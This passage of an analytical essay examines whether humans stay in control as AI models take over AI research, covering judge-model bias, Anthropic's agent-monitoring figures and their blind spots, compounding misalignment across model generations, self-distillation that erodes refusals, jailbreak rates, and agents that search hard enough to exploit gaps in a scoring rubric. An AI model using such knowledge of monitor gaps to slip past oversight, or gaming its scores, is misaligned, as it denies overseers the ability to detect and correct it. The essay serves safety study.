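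The methods didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents had been working towards a high score on the rubric, which didn't guarantee that a method would work in production. This is the weak point in the tool view's third step, in which people check the result against the goal. In this case the check worked, because someone tried the methods on production models and found the problem. But an agent that searches hard enough for a high score will tend to find gaps in what the rubric measures, and people have to look beyond the score to detect them.

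Agents did less well in a test judged by experts. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' authors then judged the two resulting studies and rejected both. This is weak evidence, because there were only two cases and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. But it fits Narayanan's expectation that models will improve fastest where a program can check the result.

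### Choosing the next step

The many small decisions about what to try next fall between running an experiment and setting a research programme. Anthropic tested Claude models on these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. For each session, it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher made the better suggestion.

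Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the 129 moments (about 66), and Mythos Preview won 64% (about 83) in April 2026. The improvement is probably real, but the sample is small, so chance could account for a fair part of it.

The level of the win rate is harder to interpret than its rise, because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher was known to have gone wrong, and any sensible alternative would have a good chance of beating the researcher's choice. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

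A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix. Suppose that researchers make a strong move in a share q of all moments and go astray in the rest. Taking 20% and 64% as the model's chances in the two cases, its suggestion would be better in

0.20 · q + 0.64 · (1 − q)

of them, which is more than half only if q is below about 0.32. A researcher who goes astray seven times out of ten would do slightly better to let the model decide. Most presumably do better than that, and for them the model is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

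The second set of moments also served as a check on judge bias. If the Claude judge simply favored Claude's suggestions, it should have preferred them there too, and it mostly didn't. This rules out a blanket preference, but a bias of a few points would be hard to detect in samples of this size. The same caution applies to Anthropic's results for its coding agent, Claude Code, because a Claude judge decided what counted as success. Anthropic reported that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months.

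So far, researchers can accept or reject a model's advice about the next step. That could change without any formal decision. If researchers find that the advice is right more often each month, they could reasonably start accepting it by default, and the model would in effect be choosing the experiments. Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

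### Direction, and how to measure it

Who decides what a laboratory works on is the hardest question to answer from outside. The most detailed attempt to measure it uses a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. (O*NET is a database that economists use to describe what people do in some 1,000 American occupations. Its entry for computer scientists lists such broad tasks that it is little use for tracking AI research.) Epoch's staff then rated how far current AI automates each task, using these automation levels:

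| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Large pieces of the work | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
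| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human workflow, and a list of human tasks would not include that progress.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own work based on the scale. By August, Claude had reached level 4, "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. No measured area had reached level 5, where an AI system would identify a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it without human involvement.

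Claude did much of the measuring, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. If that evaluator tends to overrate or underrate Claude's part, the index will be too high or too low, and it is hard to guess which. Work records also favour tasks that leave a written trace, so the index may miss important decisions made in conversation, such as an agreement over lunch to drop a research programme.

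The index rose from below 1% to 26% in six months, but the underlying change may have been more gradual. The index counts tasks that have reached level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to it at about the same time.

The more serious limitation for the dispute between the two views is that an automation level describes how much of a task AI performs and how closely people supervise it, but not what the task decides. Rewriting a data loader and filtering a pretraining collection could both be at level 4, because a person makes a high-level request and approves the result in each case. But only the filter applies a standard that could favour one trait over another. If the 378 specific categories counted equally, moving one from level 3 to level 4 would raise the headline figure by about a quarter of a percentage point,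 whether it was "format log files" or "score answers for honesty".

The index is relevant to control because it reflects who makes the decisions during a task. At level 3, people still make the intermediate choices, such as which examples to leave out or which of two failed runs to investigate. At level 4, the model makes those choices and people mostly see the outcome.

Evidence about who sets the direction of model development is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. The study covered users in general, and an AI laboratory's own researchers may delegate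 more.

Human attention seems to be the limiting factor inside Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from a company study that by August 2026, the interactive agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Agents that wait for an answer aren't setting the direction, but the delay gives the company a reason to let them proceed without one.

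In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. There is little reason to doubt this, but a research priority is something like "make the model better at long tasks". A company's leaders can choose every priority and still leave the grading of a million answers to a judge model.

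The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated for 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the report as finding that human researchers remain in charge, with models as their research assistants. The passages from the report in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) are a little more guarded. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw some signs that autonomous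 contributions would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR set out to measure acceleration, so even the unredacted version may not record who writes the criteria for Anthropic's judge models.

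Some critics think this falls well short of self-improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June 2026 essay a "bait and switch" because he thought it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. His description fits the evidence on code, experiments and research priorities, but it fits less well for data and rewards, where a model can influence its successor even when people direct the work and nobody would describe the system as improving itself.

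The tool view draws mostly on the "sets the criterion" and "approves" columns of the table below, where people appear in almost every cell. The selection view draws mostly on the column between them, and its case is strongest in the rows on web text, rewards and training environments. People have kept the most control over the decisions that look most important, such as what to research, and have delegated more of the routine work that determines how a model behaves.

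| Decision | Who proposes | Who sets the criterion | Who applies it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which web text to keep | Mostly the people who wrote the text | People, in a prompt or by choosing held-back text | A model, or a classifier trained on its ratings | People, from the test scores of models trained on the result |
| Which answers to reward | The model in training | People, in principles or rubrics, sometimes with comments from earlier models | A judge model, which may be the model in training | People, for the finished model and not for each answer |
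| What a training environment rewards | A model, at a person's request | A person in outline, a model in much of the detail | An automatic check or a judge model | A person, probably from a sample |
| Which learning rule to use (Oh and colleagues) | A search program, within a range people define | People, by choosing games and scores | The games' own scoring | People |
| Which experiments to run on a set problem | Agents | People, in a scoring rubric | Agents, guided by their scores | People, by trying the result elsewhere |
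| What to try next in an investigation | People, with suggestions from models | People | People | People |
| What to research | People | People | People | People, by the companies' own account |

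## Does choosing the goal and approving the result keep people in control?

On the tool view, people stay in control if they choose the goal and approve the result, no matter how much of the work models do in between. Older cases of delegation give some idea of what the person at the top actually controls.

### Directors and breeders

The director of a large laboratory may not have run an experiment in years, but she still controls the laboratory because she decides which questions to pursue, hires people, reads their results and stops projects that go nowhere. Anthropic describes a similar division of work among its own staff. New employees fix a faulty button that someone has pointed out, more experienced ones work out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. If Claude takes over the junior work, people could move to the more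 senior work.

But a director relies on more than her power to approve results. She probably once did the technicians' work herself, so she knows what a suspicious result looks like. Her staff also trained in different places, so they rarely all make the same mistake, while a thousand copies of one model may well all make it.

Animal breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders choose among variants they didn't design. They shaped dogs, sheep and pigeons for centuries without knowing any genetics. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder picks parents to reach a definite aim. Darwin reports that the pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright claimed he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals without intending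 to change the breed, but they change it over generations.

Darwin's example of unconscious selection is a pair of sheep flocks. Two owners had each bred from the same original stock of Leicester sheep for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of bringing in outside blood. Yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties. Darwin put this down to small differences in what each owner preferred. (Chance probably contributed too, since traits drift at random in small flocks.)

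Even methodical selection had side effects. Fanciers succeeded in breeding tumbler pigeons with very short beaks, but Darwin repeats a claim that in the best strains more chicks died in the egg than broke out of it, so the fanciers had to help them hatch.

The breeders' record therefore supports the tool view for traits that a breeder names and can see. Other traits changed without anyone deciding they should, and approving each generation of sheep didn't prevent this, because every animal the owners kept met their standards. Even the breeders' unintended preferences were their own. A company that uses its current model to judge the next one has less control in this respect, because it may also be selecting for the model's preferences.

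### Who draws up the options

Whoever draws up a list of options limits what anyone can choose from it. Information theory puts a number on this. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a person picks one of k options, the pick conveys at most

log₂ k bits

A director who chooses one of 8 proposals contributes at most 3 bits of information to the design by that choice. The rest of the design comes from the instructions, the proposer or chance.

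According to Anthropic, its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Someone has to shorten the list before a director sees it. Suppose a model cuts 400 ideas to 8 and the director picks one. Choosing one idea from 400 takes about 8.6 bits of information, of which the model supplied 5.6 and the director 3. Someone who reviews one proposal at a time and approves 95% of them supplies even less, about 0.29 bits per decision on average.

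In data selection, specifying which 100,000 documents to keep out of a million can take about 469,000 bits of information, but a person who picks one of eight finished selections by comparing their test scores supplies only three bits.

This argument is weaker than it seems because the number of bits in a decision doesn't measure its importance. The decision to release a model is a single bit, while most of the 469,000 bits settle questions like which of two similar recipes to keep. Those choices affect a model's traits only if many of them push in the same direction. Small choices also add up, since ten rounds of picking one option in eight convey up to 30 bits, enough to single out one design in a billion. This is how breeders achieved so much through selection alone.

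People also convey information through their instructions. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-word instruction might convey more than a thousand bits. By this measure, people control much more by stating the goal carefully than by approving the result. That advantage shrinks as models need less instruction. Anthropic's staff can already give Claude an underspecified problem and let it find the method. Once, a routine upgrade to a computing cluster was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The short instruction did no harm there because everyone could tell whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

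The person who makes a choice may not be the one responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a case in which a captain makes Jim choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. According to the analysis it cites, the captain is responsible for Jim's choice because he is the "choice architect". If a model draws up the options, someone must be responsible for letting it do so.

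### From words to a score

Training needs a number, so a goal stated in words has to become a score. Take the instruction that a model should be honest about uncertainty. One way to score it is to reward phrases that admit doubt, but a model trained on that score may learn to hedge about the capital of France. Another is to ask the model for its confidence q in each answer and give it

score = −(q − y)²

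where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is right with probability p, its average score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q = p. It does best by stating exactly as much confidence as its record supports.

The second version is a good case for the tool view. Even if a model proposed the formula, a person can read it, work out what it encourages and approve it with full understanding. But the formula needs an answer key, and nobody has one for whether a reply was tactful or left out something the user needed to hear. For those judgments, the company has to rely on a rubric and a judge model.

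The people who approved the rubric approved its wording, but what it rewards in practice depends on how the judge applies it. Suppose the company replaces the judge with a newer model. The rubric stays the same, so an audit of the company's stated goals would find no change, but answers that used to score seven may now score six. If the new judge also favors model-written prose more than people do, as the judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiments did, the effective goal has moved away from the stated one without anyone deciding to change it.

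### How much a person can check

A careful reviewer might catch such a shift, but reviewers' time is limited. Anthropic measured some of its own oversight in August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the company tracks coverage, latency and escalation rate. These are roughly how much of the agents' activity the monitors see, how quickly they respond and how often they pass a case on.

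Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. During the month it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate offline system checks activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, those with the highest priority, go to a person.

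People see about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At twenty minutes each, reading only the flagged ones would take more than 800 people working full time.

Anthropic's staff look at more AI work each week than the 50 pieces counted in these figures, which leave out researchers reading the results of their own experiments and engineers reviewing code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a measure of the company's ability to oversee and intervene in the actions of agents. The monitors are meant to catch threats, including ones that build up gradually across several agents. An agent that writes a reward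 slightly too favourable to confident answers has done what someone asked, so a monitor for misconduct would have no grounds to stop it.

The low block rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of behaviour. If a share m of decisions is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction s of those, and it wrongly blocks a fraction f of the rest, then

share blocked = s·m + f·(1 − m)

Anthropic's figure gives only the left-hand side of the equation, leaving the three quantities on the right unknown. If the monitor was perfect, one decision in 47,000 was harmful. If it caught only a tenth of the harmful decisions and raised no false alarms, one decision in 4,700 was harmful. Every block could also have been a false alarm, so the figure alone doesn't show that the monitor catches anything. A company can estimate s, the share of harmful decisions the monitor catches, by planting actions it knows to be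 harmful and counting how many the monitor stops.

There is better evidence that ordinary review is under strain. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. It is therefore useful as a second check on code that people have approved, but a poor substitute for human review. One employee wrote of the days when everything breaks: "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The Indian Express reported that by the autumn, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But if output per person did grow twelvefold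 while reading time stayed the same, people could read only a twelfth of the share they read before.

Factories face the same problem and inspect samples. If an inspector draws 3,000 items at random and finds no defect, the true defect rate is very probably below 0.1%. The 50 cases that reach people at Anthropic aren't a random sample, because the system picks them by priority. Sampling works for defects visible in a single item, such as a reward function that rewards an empty answer.

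A judge's bias usually isn't visible in a single item. In the earlier example, a judge with a slight preference for one programming language picked the favoured answer 55 times in 100 when two answers were equally good. Each pick is defensible on its own, so a reviewer with unlimited time could approve them all without noticing the bias. Detecting it fairly reliably would mean collecting about 800 pairs of equally good answers and counting the picks. A company can do this for a trait it already suspects, but not for every trait it hasn't thought of, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't change that.

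### A standard for real control

The debate over autonomous weapons has produced a stricter standard than human approval. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control", under which people rather than computers remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Kozlovski notes that the idea has remained rather vague and contested in law. It became popular partly because a person supervising a system that runs at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities may have only nominal control over it.

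Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because someone can be present and able to intervene but lack the information or options to do it sensibly. Control doesn't require constant supervision either. A pilot who lets a collision-avoidance system steer in a split-second emergency can still be responsible for the outcome because of the checks they made or skipped before take-off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Both can be applied to a company's decision about whether to adopt a model-written reward for honesty about uncertainty.

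Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, including in cases that haven't come up yet. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would have to differ to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs.

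The reward could respond to polished prose instead of honesty, much as the wolf classifier responded to snow. The developers want to reward honesty so that users know when to doubt an answer. To test whether the reward tracks honesty, they could write pairs of answers that differ only in honesty and check that the honest one scores higher. They could also write pairs that are equally honest, one elegant and one clumsy, and check that the scores hardly differ. A rise in the average score during training can't replace these tests, since the wolf classifier also did well on the photographs it was first tried on.

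Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any ill will. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

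A laboratory could easily repeat this. Suppose an engineer knows that the model-written reward mostly counts hedging phrases, but leaves the decision about using it to the head of post-training, who approves it believing that the engineer's tests covered the matter. The engineer understands the reward and the head of post-training has signed off on it, but no one at the company satisfies the tracing condition. Before training starts, the company could look for someone who does by asking who can predict which of two new answers the reward will prefer, and who will take responsibility for the resulting model.

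Judge bias may differ from Thompson's altered compiler on both of the two conditions. The compiler served Thompson's purpose, though not that of the colleagues who used it, and he understood exactly what he had done. A bias that a judge model picked up in its own training may not respond to anyone's reasons, and possibly no one understands it.

This standard has weaknesses as a test of developers' control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed it to settle moral responsibility, and a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies it. It requires only one person to understand, and it doesn't specify how reliable the tracking must be. Still, it gives a usable answer. Choosing the goal and approving the result keep people in control when the score tracks their reasons and somebody understands why, as when the goal is to make a training program run faster without changing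 its output. When a reward or data filter depends on how a judge interprets ordinary words, a company has to show that both conditions hold, which its approval procedure doesn't do.

### Keeping people in the choice of problems

One response is to involve people before the options are fixed. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper from Meta's research group FAIR, proposes building AI systems to do AI research with people. It contrasts this "co-improvement" with self-improvement, in which people build the first system and it then improves itself without them.

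Weston and Foerster propose that people and AI share every step of the research cycle. They would jointly define the goals, decide what a benchmark should measure and build it, think up methods, plan and run experiments, and analyse the errors. To get there, developers would measure how well a model collaborates on research and train it to do better, much as they have done for coding. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than pursuing full autonomy, because people and models are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer at each step.

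Their survey of existing methods sorts self-improvement by whether the system is allowed to change its weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. Constitutional AI and models that reward themselves fall in a group where the weights, data and objective can all change. The open problems they list for that group are ensuring that the values are right and checking that the system's own judgements are reliable. The same two problems arise under the selection view.

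Co-improvement answers the argument about options fairly well, since a person who helps write the proposals conveys far more than one who picks among eight. It helps less with scoring a million answers, because no person can take part in each judgement. It would also involve models in decisions that, by the companies' own account, people still make alone. Weston and Foerster want humans and AI to develop values and constitutions together, so a model would help set the criterion as well as apply it. The proposal doesn't settle who gives way when the human and the AI disagree, and that determines whether people would have more control than they have now. The proposal includes no experiments, and its prediction about speed remains untested.

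Competition is the most serious objection to having people and AI choose research problems together. Suppose that this step takes one day of a ten-day research cycle. A rival that leaves people out of it finishes in nine days. Now suppose that better models shrink the other nine days to half a day. The company that keeps people involved needs a day and a half per cycle, while its rival needs half a day. To keep up, the human contribution would have to make each cycle three times as productive. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, which would weaken their argument from complementary skills over time.

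A company that values human involvement for safety could accept the slower pace, but its rivals might not. Anthropic makes the same point about pausing development, arguing that if a single laboratory stops, this mostly changes who is in front. A pause that works needs several laboratories in several countries to agree and to be able to verify that the others have stopped. A shared rule that people must take part in choosing problems and writing rewards would be even harder to verify. A large training run uses chips and electricity that an inspector might detect, but to check whether people had really helped write a reward, the inspector would have to question them, because a company in a hurry could have someone sign off on a reward without taking part in writing it.

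## Do alignment lessons from earlier models still hold?

Developers don't have to get a model right the first time if they can fix its failures in the next one. Much of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, has proceeded this way. Someone notices a failure, the developers trace its cause and change the training, and they keep that change for the next model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4. Staff then noticed that a playful "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". With the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared training outputs that mentioned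 goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

This kind of iterative alignment needs three assumptions to hold:

- Developers can trace the failure to a choice that someone made and recorded.
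- Whoever evaluates the model, person or machine, doesn't share the fault.
- There is time to apply the fix before the next generation trains.

Even where these lessons hold, safety does not improve steadily from one generation to the next. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for prompts that get harmful answers out of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Mitra ran each test only three times and calls the pattern directional. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models but fell for two other families. Neither study attributes the setbacks to AI-assisted development, so a decline in safety from one model to the next is weak evidence for the selection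 view.

### When no single example is to blame

OpenAI could trace the goblins because the Nerdy style had its own reward with a known purpose. Tracing is harder when the model supplies its own training data, as in the experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026).

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request x together with an extra cue f, and the student sees only x. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

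p(answer | x) → p(answer | x, f)

The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with 20 harmful requests that their models all refused or answered safely. They used phrases such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls" as cues, neither of which made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests.

The models nevertheless became steadily less safe. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 97%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B went from 26% to 94%. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect. When a simulated user praised the refusals instead, compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

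A developer who searched this training data for the bad example would find refusals and compliments, but could still trace the fault to the procedure by training a second model without that procedure and comparing the two. Some harmless-looking material is riskier than the rest. Randomly chosen harmless requests did no damage, but harmless requests that Abdel Sadek and colleagues picked with a special search raised compliance to 83% in Qwen. They suggest that developers could use the same search as a first, loose filter. However, the search compares the safe model with one that has already gone wrong, so a developer would need an example of the fault before looking for its source.

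These figures overstate the danger for a large developer. The experimenters reported each model at the point in training where it scored worst for safety, and each "generation" was a single small update, not a new product. A company would also normally do more safety training and test the result.

Long chains of models make tracing harder still. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that the same failure in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it, since it may have some other shared cause. Telling the two apart requires records of where each model's data came from and separate tests of each descendant. Removing the original source of a failure may not eliminate it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality.

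### When the evaluator has the same fault

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could see the decline because their judges were outside the training loop. One was a fixed model built on Mistral, and the other was Qwen3 14B, presumably in its original state. If each new model had also replaced the judge, the scoring might have drifted along with the behaviour being scored.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a laboratory where copies of a model called Agent N carry out the research meant to align Agent N+1, and people combine the results into an overall safety assessment. They assume that Agent N isn't sabotaging anything, but they worry that its honest mistakes will be hard to find, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others.

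Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, and each gives some evidence that Agent N+1 has no hidden goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less evidence studies provide when they share a theory that might be wrong. Before any studies, there is a 20% chance that the new model has a hidden goal. A model without one always passes a study, while a model with one passes a third of the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the 20% to about 0.0004%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a model with a hidden goal passes every study, the probability after ten passes is about 2.4%. That is nearly 6,000 times higher, and it would still be about 2.4% after a hundred passes.

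Human research teams also share theories, but Bowkis and colleagues expect stronger correlations among copies of one model, which have the same weights and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases. For now, people invent most of the measures of alignment, and agents optimise against them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually write the measures too, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that relies on it.

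Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than experimental evidence, and it applies mainly to questions that experts can't judge reliably, unlike the goblins, which were easy to judge. They accept that repeated testing corrects mistakes in most fields, as it eventually did when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But they think alignment can't rely on this for the worst failures, because a company might learn that its assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous model.

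### When the next model is already in training

OpenAI first clearly saw the goblins in November and retired the Nerdy personality in March, about four months later. By the time it found the root cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training. Staff noticed the new model's fondness for goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI had to suppress the habit with a written instruction. (The company doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty reward, but it does say that reusing model outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit.)

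The delay before a fix has three parts:

delay = time to notice + time to trace + time to repair

If the delay is four months, the fix will often be ready for the next model when a new one starts training every six months, but about two models will start training with the fault when a new one starts every two. Faster development therefore weakens this assumption unless the three parts of the delay shorten at the same rate. Codex helped trace the fault in this case, but noticing it still depended largely on users and employees finding the metaphors strange.

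### The compounding scenario

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes a scenario in which such faults build up. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and this could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control of them. The scenario belongs to the last of the essay's three possible futures, in which AI systems fully design their successors. Anthropic says that how alignment would turn out in that future is one of the things it is least certain about. Models might instead be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people haven't, or wise enough to stop development. The essay also considers that people may be unable to build tools to show which of these is happening.

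Compounding requires more than a fault that gets passed on. Let g be the factor by which a rare fault would multiply in each generation if nobody intervened, and k the share of it that developers remove. Its frequency then changes by

g · (1 − k)

per generation. Take a fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 and would double each time. With no correction, it appears in about a tenth of answers after ten generations. If developers remove 60% of it each time, it falls to about one in 93,000, but if they remove only 40%, it rises to about one in 1,600. The critical value is 50%, which works in the same way as the critical human share in curated retraining.

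Nobody has published g for a leading company's models. Roe and colleagues' chains suggest that it is usually below 1 when models imitate their predecessors and can exceed 1 when developers apply successive rounds of preference training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cautions that existing studies of models that hide their behaviour during training don't by themselves show that models drift from one update to the next.

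### Models that repair other models

AI might also raise k, the share of a fault that developers remove. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported the largest test so far.

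They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. There were ten:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a disguised harmful request succeeds
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
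- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the others could build on it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

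A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, much like the measure in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't score well by fixing one version of jailbreaking and ignoring the rest.

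According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence that methods carry over to other models than Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gave, because that project's methods didn't transfer cleanly to production models. But the larger models were from the same period, not a later generation, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a real successor would go through.

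For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human figure is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with people choosing the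 tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining the methods the agents find.

### Who defined the failures and the tests?

People chose the ten failures and the public tests for them. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that the marking was correct and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure. So in this part of the study, people set the criterion and could inspect it, as the tool view requires. A model can repair a named failure faster than people can when there is a good test for it.

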